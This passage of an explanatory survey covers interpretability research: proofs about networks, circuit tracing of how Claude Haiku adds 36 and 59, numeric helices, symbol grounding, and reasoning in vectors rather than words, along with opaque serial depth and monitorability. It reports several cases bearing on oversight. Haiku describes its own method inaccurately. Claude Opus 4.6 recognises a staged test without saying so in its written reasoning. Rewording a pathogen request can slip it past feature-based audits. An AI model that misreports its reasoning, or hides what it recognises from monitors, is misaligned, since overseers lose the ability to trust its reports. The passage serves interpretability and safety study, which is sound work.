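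### Guarantees for language models

Every proof so far concerns a network trained for one small task, and people worked out each one by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) explores a way to automate this. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe a model's vectors in many layers at once, as combinations of a few features. A general procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes.

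The proof would track the gap between the model and the crosscoder's description from layer to layer. Each layer can widen the gap by some factor and also adds a new error. If every layer could double the gap, an early error could grow about a thousandfold over ten layers. For a small language model that writes simple stories, the method gives informative bounds within single middle layers but none for the whole model.

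Other researchers limit the guarantee to inputs close to a given one. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves, for example, that the same parts of the input get the most attention throughout a small region around the original input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents an automated method with provable guarantees for finding circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, and applies it to vision models.

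In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) combine this approach with a critique of the field. They point out that most interpretations of large language models describe a simpler stand-in network, which imitates part of the model and has only a few active features at a time, each labeled in ordinary language. In their main example, the strongest features for a request about growing a pathogen concern pathogens. When the request is slightly reworded, the strongest features concern workplace culture, so a safety auditor who relied on them would let it through.

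They tested stand-ins for five families of open models by comparing the 20 strongest features before and after such changes. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of different features across both sets, so identical sets score 1. In the worst-affected layer, replacing one word with a synonym left an overlap of between 0.27 and 0.70, depending on the model and the type of stand-in. When a language model rephrased the sentence, the overlap was between 0.05 and 0.38, where 0.05 means about two shared features.

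This doesn't by itself show that the stand-ins are inaccurate, because the model's own calculation may have changed too. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge this, and report that GPT-2 predicted a different next word after 21% of the single-synonym changes. Stable features wouldn't prove accuracy either, since a stand-in whose features never changed would get a perfect overlap score.

Ladner and Althoff therefore measure the difference between the stand-in and the model directly. Working one layer at a time, they enclose the vectors that the reworded sentences produce in a continuous region. A verifier then computes limits on the difference between the two outputs for every point in the region, including points nobody has tried. These limits are reliable but can be loose. For example, if x lies between 1 and 2, then 3x lies between 3 and 6 and 2x between 2 and 4, so a simple verifier gives limits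 of −1 and 4 for 3x − 2x, although it equals x and so lies between 1 and 2. To see how loose their limits are, they also search for inputs that make the difference as large as possible.

In GPT-2, both the proved limits and the largest differences found grew in later layers, so the limits grew not only because of a weakness in the verifier. Retraining a stand-in for the sixth layer with the verifier's limits as part of the loss reduced the proved limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proved to survive every rewording.

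Ladner and Althoff have not yet extended the guarantee to a whole language model. That would require each layer's region to contain everything the previous layer can produce, and the region for GPT-2's sixth layer is still about five times too small. They also warn that an accurate stand-in might have no feature for something dangerous that the model represents. A language model writes the feature labels by summarising the inputs that activate each feature, so a proof that the stand-in's numbers are close to the model's doesn't show that a feature labelled "pathogen" is about pathogens.

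## How a language model adds two numbers, and how that differs from symbolic calculation

Nobody can yet prove much about a whole language model from its weights, but researchers can trace parts of how one computes a particular sum. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model gets the correct answer, 95, by a different method from the one people learn at school.

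### An estimate and a last digit

To add 36 and 59 by the school method, a pupil starts with the ones. Since 6 + 9 = 15, the pupil writes 5 and carries 1, and then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 gives the tens. Haiku works along several paths at once. Some estimate the size of the sum. On these paths, features (labelled patterns in the model's vectors) for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another path finds only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The paths combine in the last layers, and 95 gets the highest score.

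The estimate and the last digit are enough to determine the sum. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is closest to the right one. The estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so the sum is 95. The school method needs the carry to get the tens digit right, but here the estimate makes the carry unnecessary.

The feature for the endings 6 and 9 works like one entry in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs such entries as an intermediate step between the two numbers and their sum. A feature adds up what it receives from the two numbers and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. A feature that detected every sum equal to 5 would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both totals would have to pass the threshold. But the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 consist of the same four contributions, paired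 differently, so at least one of them would pass it as well, and the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced how the model reached the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before. The reply is partly right, since the model does combine 6 and 9, but the traced paths contain no carry. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately, through weight changes that improved its predictions.

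### How the researchers traced the paths

The method relies on a stand-in network, like the ones that Ladner and Althoff criticise. It has five steps:

1. The researchers train the stand-in to reproduce the output of the model's neuron layers. The one for Haiku has 30 million features, of which only a few hundred are active at any point in a text.
2. For the prompt they want to study, they keep the model's own attention pattern and add a correction wherever the stand-in's numbers differ from the model's.
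3. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones. A contribution is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection, so an activity of 4 and a strength of 0.5 contribute 2. The result is a graph of which features drive which.
4. They remove the least influential nine tenths or so of the graph and group similar features by hand.
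5. They change features in the real model and compare the effects with what the graph predicts.

The last step matters most because the first four describe only the stand-in. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues reversed groups of features by setting them to the negative of their original values. Reversing "ends in 6" suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the estimate mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should give the last digit of 6 + 6 and an answer of 92, but the model answered 91. The 98 doesn't quite fit the labels either, since 88 also ends in 8 and is closer to 92. There is good evidence that the model works out the size and the last digit separately, but "near 92" only roughly describes the estimate.

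The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to one part of the text rather than another. When Haiku picks option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph mostly shows that the letter B came from option B, not how the model identified the right option. Nobody can interpret the corrections, and even the best stand-in for Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22%. The stand-in may also reach the right numbers by a different mechanism from the model's. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the stand-in and the model, the effects were similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

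Feature labels are unusually easy to check for addition, because the researchers could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The plots exposed mistakes in their labels. For example, they had thought the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 meant "the sum ends in 5", because a 5 usually came next in the ordinary text they had looked at. A researcher who labels a feature for refusing harmful requests has no complete list of cases to test the label against.

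### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) first examined how a model represents a single number. They studied three open models. On the same 10,000 sums, GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

They found that nine quantities capture most of what the models use about a number a when they add. One is a itself. The other eight are

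cos(360° × a/T) and sin(360° × a/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

For each period T, the number a goes round a circle once every T steps. A line and a circle together make a helix, where the height shows the number's size and, when T is 10, the angle shows its last digit. To add two numbers, the model can add their angles. This is the Clock method used by the small network that adds modulo 113.

| Period T | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of angles | What it shows |
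|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 |

As in the small network, a single circle leaves too little margin for error. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, but 36° apart on the circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that the models use the circles for accuracy, much as people add with digits instead of a slide rule.

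Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running it on a sum such as 20 + 59 and replacing its vector for 20 with the nine-number description of 36. If the description holds what the model needs, the score for 95, the answer to 36 + 59, should rise. It rose by up to 7.21 points on average, compared with 8.34 for the real vector of 36 and 6.13 for a standard statistical summary of the same length. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result. Removing the helix from the vectors also damaged addition about as much as removing the vectors altogether.

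In GPT-J, attention copies the two numbers' helices to the end of the prompt. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the angles, which was also missing from the first account of the small network. The helix also did worse than the statistical summary on division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the vectors probably contain other structure that those tasks use.

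Ameisen and colleagues think the helix and their own paths largely agree, since both combine information about size with information about remainders. But Haiku also has features for answers that start with particular digits, such as 95 followed by anything, and waves with these periods can't describe those features.

### The same sum on paper

| Property | School method | Language model |
|---|---|---|
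| States | A digit from 0 to 9 and a carry of 0 or 1 | Vectors that vary continuously |
| Identity across uses | A 6 is the same symbol in every sum | Some features recur in very different texts, others seem tied to one context |
| Rules | Someone wrote them down beforehand | The weights determine them, and any statement of them is a hypothesis |
| Reuse in new combinations | The column rule works for numbers of any length | Researchers have found examples but have no guarantee |
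| A single error | It sits in one column | It may shift many scores slightly |
| Copying and checking by others | Anyone can copy the lines and check them | Anyone with the weights can repeat the run, but that doesn't show that it adds |

The contrast in the first row is less sharp than it looks. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a study by Chen and others that found implicit discrete states in the vectors of models doing multi-digit arithmetic. Computer chips also store discrete states in a continuous medium, with any voltage close enough to a standard level counting as a 1. Chips restore the voltage at each step, so small errors don't build up. Kantamneni and Tegmark leave open whether language models do anything comparable when they add.

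Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 in surprising places. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, founded in 1960, where the model had to predict the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers swapped in the feature for numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Such features can also serve as an intermediate step. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but they also help activate the features that produce 27.

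Other features are narrower than a symbol would be. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active for all of them. This may result from the stand-in rather than from Haiku itself, because larger stand-ins had more specialised features.

A formal check can get hold of every step on paper. In each column, the two digits plus the incoming carry must equal the written digit plus ten times the outgoing carry:

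6 + 9 + 0 = 5 + 10 × 1

3 + 5 + 1 = 9 + 10 × 0.

Multiplying the second line by 10 and adding it to the first gives 36 + 59 + 10 = 95 + 10, so 36 + 59 = 95. A checker that tests the columns and matches each carry to the next column is therefore sound for numbers of any length. If a pupil forgets the carry and writes 85, the checker can also identify which column is wrong.

For the network, someone can check the answer by adding the numbers another way, or run the model on all 10,000 sums and count the mistakes. Kantamneni and Tegmark did the latter and found that Llama gets about 200 wrong. A second computer can also repeat every multiplication in the run and get the same results, apart from small rounding differences. But this shows only that these weights give this output, and a run that ended in a wrong answer, such as 94, would pass the same check. Unlike the column equations, which are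 claims about addition, the network's multiplications are claims about its weights. To use them to show that the sum is right, a checker needs an interpretation of the vectors and a proof that it is accurate enough. Researchers have both only for very small networks.

### Whether structure needs symbols

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that thought needs symbols with parts. Someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, as we would expect if the two thoughts contain the same parts in a different arrangement. But if each thought were just a pattern of activity in a network, a mind might be able to have one and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network either lacks such structure and can't explain thought, or has it and merely implements a symbol system, as a chip implements a program.

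Paul Smolensky replied that a vector can have parts that no single number in it stands for. His construction, the tensor product representation, gives each role its own vector, multiplies it by whatever fills the role, and adds the results. In a very simple case, let the role of tens digit be (0.6, 0.8) and the role of ones digit be (0.8, −0.6). Then 36 becomes

3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 6 × (0.8, −0.6) = (6.6, −1.2).

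The digits of 36 can be recovered from the vector (6.6, −1.2), although neither number in it is one of those digits. Multiplying each number in the vector by the corresponding number in the ones role and adding the products gives 6.6 × 0.8 + 1.2 × 0.6 = 6. The same operation with the tens role gives 3.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the 3 and the 6 are not really present in such a vector, so they can't cause anything. The experiments on Haiku count against this as a general objection. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the last digit of the answer but not the tens digit, as one would expect if a part of the representation had its own effect.

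Fodor and Pylyshyn's other point, that nothing guarantees a network will treat similar cases alike, is stronger. Applying the column rule correctly gives the right answer to every sum, whereas Llama gets most sums right. All three models Kantamneni and Tegmark studied do worse with larger numbers.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues looked for something closer to a variable, a symbol that can stand for anything (*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025). They gave Llama 3 70B two examples of a pattern, such as "cat, dog, cat" and "pen, sky, pen", followed by "tree, cup". The correct next word is "tree", and the model solved problems like this 95% of the time. The words were random, so the model couldn't rely on familiar combinations.

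Researchers traced the answer to three groups of attention heads, the units that move information between words. Heads in early layers mark each word by its role in the pattern. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next. Heads in later layers look up the word with that role.

To separate a word's role from the word itself, the researchers compared "cat, dog, cat" with "dog, cat, cat". Both end in the same word, but it repeats the first word in one group and the second in the other. The researchers copied the output of particular heads from a prompt with one pattern into a prompt with the other. This should change the model's answer from "tree" to "cup" if the output held the role, but leave it unchanged if the output held only the word. Outputs from the early and middle groups of heads pushed the answer toward "cup". When the researchers switched off the most important heads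 in any one group, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. They had to switch off almost all of the less important heads to get the same effect.

This is strong evidence for something like a variable, but only an approximate one. The outputs of the first two groups still carried some information about the particular words, and Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why models reason better about some subjects than others. In algebra, x behaves the same way whatever it stands for, so *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* goes too far in describing these findings as "genuine, structured symbolic computations".

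*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) follows up by training networks from scratch on a similar task. Networks that saw few words and few rules first solved the task with simple statistics and developed symbolic mechanisms only with further training. This delay resembles the grokking seen in the small addition network.

Yang and colleagues see their result as support for Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that abstract reasoning needs symbols, but also as evidence that a network can learn symbols instead of having them built in. The result also supports Smolensky's view that symbolic rules describe a network only approximately. The column rule would fully explain Llama's addition if Llama implemented it exactly, but explaining the 200 mistakes requires looking at the vectors.

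### Whether an undeciphered vector means anything

A symbol system can have perfect structure and still not be about anything. Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. He proposed that some symbols must get their meaning from the ability to recognise things through the senses. People can then define other symbols using these, so someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "striped horse".

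Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask the same question about neural networks in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises their argument that replacing symbols with vectors doesn't solve the problem, because relations among vectors are no more connected to the world than relations among words. Of the five kinds of grounding they distinguish, they consider referential grounding, the connection between a representation and what it stands for, the most important. A representation can have this connection through its history of causes and effects, so on their view some models trained only on text can have it. They give particular weight to training in which people judge a model's answers, though they think a model can do without it in limited domains. They don't claim that such models understand language.

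The citation of *Polymer* shows how this could work. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, so people citing it wrote down that date. Training then adjusted the model's weights to predict such dates. If the feature for the endings 6 and 9 has its present role because it helped predict them correctly, it is connected to the world through the people who wrote the citations. Someone who thinks grounding requires senses will still say the model has only learned what people write about journals.

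What a vector refers to is a separate question from what it does in a calculation, which can have an answer even if nobody knows it. The feature for the endings 6 and 9 had the same effects before anyone labelled it and while the researchers had the wrong label for it. Experiments showed which label was better, whereas the farmer could simply decide that −2 sheep was a debt.

Some vectors may have no translation into human concepts. Some of the numbers in a network may be noise that the model doesn't use, and others may do something definite for which no person has a concept. A description that predicted every effect of the vector labeled "near 92" might take pages, in which case the label would be only a rough summary. Still, failing to decipher a vector doesn't show that it is meaningless.

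### Patterns the model is ready to put into words

Some of a model's vectors may be much easier to translate than others. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a set of patterns that the model is ready to express in words. The researchers find these patterns with a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026), the lens measures a pattern's effect on the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. Roughly, a pattern stands for France if strengthening it tends to make the model say "France" sooner or later, even if the present text never mentions the country.

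Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these patterns the J-space. They write that the model can report the patterns, keep them active on request, and use them as intermediate steps in reasoning that it doesn't write down. Anthropic gives the example of France. Once the pattern for France is active, the model can use it to find the capital, the currency or the continent. This is close to the reuse that Fodor and Pylyshyn expected of symbols, because many operations can take the same representation as input.

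The researchers also prevented Claude from using its J-space. Anthropic says that Claude still conversed normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". It could still speak fluently, use correct grammar and recall simple facts without the J-space. The experiment therefore supports the claim that Claude uses the patterns in its J-space to reason, but it also shows that much of the model's processing happens outside the J-space, which is the easiest part to read.

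The name "global workspace" comes from a theory that a small share of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate thought. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, wrote one of the commentaries that Anthropic invited, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They say that the report was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is closer to a review during the work than to an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the result neither shows nor rules out that Claude has experiences.

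The lens is also limited as a way to check a calculation, because it finds patterns through the words they lead to. In 36 + 59, it might show 95 before the model writes it. But it could miss the step that determines the last digit, because no single word means "the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9".

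## Language models that reason in vectors instead of words

The language model Haiku adds 36 and 59 in one pass through its layers. A longer problem can need more steps than one pass allows, so most language models write out intermediate results and read them back in. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), a method that replaces the written results with vectors.

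### How Coconut works

An ordinary language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, in four steps:

1. It looks up a standard vector for each token so far.
2. Its layers process these vectors. The last layer's vector at the end of the text is the final hidden state.
3. It compares the final hidden state with every token in its vocabulary and picks one token.
4. The standard vector for that token becomes the next input.

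The third step discards information. If the model gives "30" a probability of 50% and "40" 45%, then picks "30", the first layer receives the same vector as if "30" had been certain.

Coconut feeds the model's final hidden state back in as its next input, without first converting it to a word. A marker after the question switches the model into this mode. After a fixed number of rounds, another marker switches the model back, and it writes the answer.

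Nobody has examples of the right vectors for a model to imitate, so Hao and colleagues started from written solutions and gradually replaced them with vectors. In one test question, Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and the model has to work out how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take her. The written solution has three lines, 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Training on problems like this starts with the full solution. In the next stage two vectors replace the first line, then four vectors replace the first two lines, and so on. At each stage the model is trained only to predict the remaining text, so the vectors don't have to encode the lines they replace, as long as they help predict what follows.

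Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on school arithmetic (GSM8k) and on two sets of logic puzzles with invented words (ProntoQA and ProsQA). In a ProsQA puzzle, the model might have to work out what Tom is from the facts that Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus and every wumpus is a zhorpus. The puzzle also contains many facts that don't help answer the question.

| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
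|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Written steps | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's training stages, but no vectors | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |

Coconut did worse than written steps on arithmetic but much better on ProsQA, where it also produced about 14 tokens per puzzle instead of 49. The last row is a control in which nothing replaced the deleted lines. The control scored almost as well as Coconut on both sets of puzzles, so the vectors can't explain much of the improvement there, though they made a bigger difference in arithmetic.

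### Whether one vector holds several branches

Hao and colleagues offered a more ambitious explanation for ProsQA. A model that writes its steps has to choose one path through the facts and may reach a dead end. They proposed that a vector can hold several paths at once, so that the model carries out a breadth-first search, checking everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on.

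The evidence came from making the model switch to words early. In a puzzle about Alex, the first step could lead to any of four terms, including "lempus" and "grimpus". After one vector, the model gave "lempus" the highest probability, 33%. After two vectors, it gave 87% to "rorpus", which follows from "grimpus". A model that had committed to "lempus" would have missed "rorpus". Across the test set, the probabilities were more spread out after the first vector than after the second.

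This evidence is weak because an ordinary model also spreads its probability over several words before it picks one, without necessarily following several lines of reasoning. A better test would remove one branch from the vector and check whether the later steps change accordingly. If the search takes place in the vectors, the model should also perform worse without them.

### Whether the models need their vectors

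Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested this in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* They retrained Coconut on GPT-2 and on Llama 3.2 1B, a newer and larger model. They also studied CODI, a related method that trains a model to reason in vectors while keeping its internal state at one key token close to that of a model that writes out its steps. All these models used six vectors.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the closing marker early, after zero to five vectors, and recorded when the answer stopped changing. The table shows the average share of the reasoning that the models needed to reach that point.

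| Task and base model | Written steps | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, GPT-2 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| ProsQA, GPT-2 | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| ProsQA, Llama | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| ProntoQA, GPT-2 | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| ProntoQA, Llama | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

On the logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer without any vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe allow that some search may happen while the model reads the question, or when its reasoning isn't cut short. But a search in the vectors can't explain Coconut's high score if the model scores as well without them.

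To find the reason, they trained models to answer immediately, in written steps or with vectors, using the same data for all three. The GPT-2 model with Coconut scored 94.2% on ProsQA both with vectors and when answering immediately, and 88.2% with written steps. The advantage therefore seems to come from the training, as Hao and colleagues' control had already suggested.

Even in arithmetic, the vectors did little to improve the scores of these three-way models. Compared with answering at once, Coconut changed the score by −0.3 points on GPT-2 and +0.9 on Llama, while CODI changed it by +5.9 on GPT-2 and −2.4 on Llama. An earlier experiment by Cywiński and others found a gain of 4.9 points for CODI on Llama, so the small differences may vary between training runs. Written steps scored higher than vectors in all four cases. The first two rows of the table show that a model that has only learned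 to answer with vectors comes to depend on them, but this doesn't mean that the problems require them.

### Reading a solution out of the vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to decode the vectors only for arithmetic, where the models used them. They compared each vector with the vocabulary, a step that Coconut skips, and listed the ten closest tokens. For the question about Carmen, the first list includes 3 and 10, and the second has 30 at the top. The fourth includes 5 and 8, and the fifth has 40 at the top. The output after the last vector is 70. Together, these numbers form the written solution without its arithmetic signs.

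A program then searched the lists for known solutions, working backwards from the final answer and requiring the numbers used in each calculation to appear before its result. When Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, the program found the standard solution 54% of the time. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and also letting the program take numbers from the question raised it to 93%. By this most lenient measure, the rate was 65% to 71% for the other three models, whose vectors mostly held results and not the numbers used to calculate them.

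For wrong answers, the program still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time. As a control, it looked for solutions to five other problems of the same length, and found at least one of them only 2% to 8% of the time, so the lists aren't long enough to fit just any solution. Longer solutions were harder to find; for Coconut on GPT-2, for example, the rate fell from 99% for two steps to 38% for five.

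Finding an expected solution in this way is weak evidence about how the model reached its answer, because the numbers may be present even if the model didn't use them as expected. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends with $100, and the task is to find how much she had at the start. The solution is 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut answered 140, apparently because it added 40 instead of subtracting it. The program still found the correct solution, because 60 was among the ten closest tokens at the answer.

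The program can also miss a valid solution that nobody listed. In a problem about crabs, the model seems to have added 36, 40 and 46 in one step, where the standard solution takes two. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore regard their rates as a lower limit on how interpretable the models are. That is reasonable for missed solutions, but Bailey's case shows that the method can also make the rates too high.

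Their second method doesn't start from a known solution:

1. Take the whole number closest to each vector as the result of a step.
2. List the calculations that could have produced it from the numbers available.
3. Change a number in the question and work out what each calculation would now give.
4. Run the model on the changed question and see which prediction is right.

In one problem, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals awarded. One vector gives 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe changed the 5 to a 6, the vector gave 16, as 22 − 6 does, while the second calculation would have given 18. When they changed the 10 to a 20, the vector still gave 17, while the second calculation would have given 7. So 22 − 5 is the better reading.

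This is stronger evidence because the calculation had to predict something new and could have failed. On 460 suitable problems, the method found a complete solution for 93% of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 if each step had to pass one of three such tests, 84% if two, and 67% if all three. The rates for wrong answers were up to 62 percentage points lower. A user could treat a missing solution as a warning, but the method isn't a sound checker, because it also verifies solutions behind some wrong answers. It worked much less well for Coconut on Llama, where the rate was up to 49 points lower than on GPT-2.

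The second method can find an unexpected calculation, but only if it consists of ordinary arithmetic on whole numbers. It would not detect, for example, information in the vectors that the question looked like a test. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which can detect a much wider range of content. One network turns a vector into text and a second turns the text back into a vector, and training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. Applied to Claude Opus 4.6 during a staged blackmail scenario, the tool produced "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model's written reasoning never mentioned a test.

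A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the text is true, because the two networks could in principle develop a private code. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, raises a similar worry about text strongly optimised to encode a model's internal states.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied only models that had learned from correct written solutions, which may be why the models' vectors were so close to the right numbers. They warn that models that learn to reason in vectors from the beginning may be harder to interpret.

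### Models that repeat their layers

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model of that kind. It needs no worked solutions, because the repetition is built into the network. Two layers turn the text into vectors e, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two final layers choose the next token. If R stands for the repeated block, round i computes

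sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁),

starting from random numbers s₀.

A classic method for finding square roots works the same way. To find √2, it starts from any positive number s and repeatedly replaces it with (s + 2/s)/2. Starting from 1 gives 1.5, 1.417 and 1.414, and starting from 3 gives 1.833, 1.462 and 1.415. Both sequences approach √2 because every round uses the number 2. Geiping and colleagues likewise supply e in every round and start from random numbers, which encourages the model to reach the same result from any starting point.

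During training, the number of rounds varied at random around an average of 32. Four of the model's eight layers repeat in each round, so with 32 rounds the model runs 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers in total. Users can choose more rounds for harder questions. Accuracy levelled off after fewer rounds on a test of simple science questions than on GSM8k.

Researchers call this design recurrent depth. Coconut runs the whole network for each vector and adds the vector to the sequence, where later steps can use it. A recurrent-depth model stays at one position in the text and updates its vectors repeatedly before it writes a token. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) notes that Coconut's reasoning takes up more of the context as it gets longer, while repeating layers uses no extra context. A recurrent-depth model can also write a chain of thought, but it does more unwritten computation between words.

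Geiping and colleagues found that some of the model's vectors move in circles when a prompt involves numbers, similar to the circles that smaller networks use for addition. But Lu and others, whose work Dilgren and Wiegreffe summarise, compared this model's vectors with its vocabulary and found no clear sequence of steps like those in a written solution. The lists of words closest to the vectors became less meaningful as the model ran more rounds.

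### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed a way to measure how much unwritten reasoning a design allows. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of simple operations between two points that people can interpret, such as two written tokens. A simple operation combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one.

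Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output:

- In the first layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which makes 2 operations in a row.
- In the second layer, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds the products in pairs (2) and applies ReLU (1), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds the products (2), which makes 3.

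The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If the output were fed straight back in as the next input, six passes would have a depth of 54. If each pass instead ended in a word that people can read, the depth would stay at 9 however many passes there were.

Strictly, the depth is that of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. Finding that minimum is usually impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. They rise slowly with the length of the text, because adding numbers in pairs takes only one more round each time the length doubles. Reasoning in vectors multiplies the depth by the number of vectors, so 1,000 vectors in a row would raise the largest Gemma model's bound to about 11.7 million. If a model could read and write vectors in a permanent memory,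 the depth would have no limit.

A model with low depth cannot carry out a very long chain of dependent steps without writing something down. What it writes may still be dishonest, and even a short unwritten chain could be harmful. High depth means only that the model could reason at length without writing.

The result also depends on which points count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this takes judgement. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Roughly, a point counts only if the model produces text there, first learned to do so from material that people can understand, and uses no invented tokens. A company can apply this rule before it trains a model, but the rule ignores any later training that makes the text hard to follow. Sheffield and colleagues therefore argue that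 developers should track and report the measure as a complement to direct tests of whether people can monitor the reasoning.

For ordinary transformers, Redwood Research, where Sheffield and colleagues work, gives the approximate formula

layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. The width is how many numbers each vector contains. Geiping and colleagues' model has a width of 5,280 and trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, so 32 rounds give about 132 × (52 + 12 + 17) = 10,692, which is less than the largest Gemma model's bound. With 320 rounds, the figure would be about 104,000. A recurrent-depth model is therefore not necessarily more opaque than today's ordinary models, and it matters how many rounds it uses.

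Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) also asks companies to share evidence on how a model's design and training affect people's ability to monitor its reasoning.

### Efficiency, power and readability

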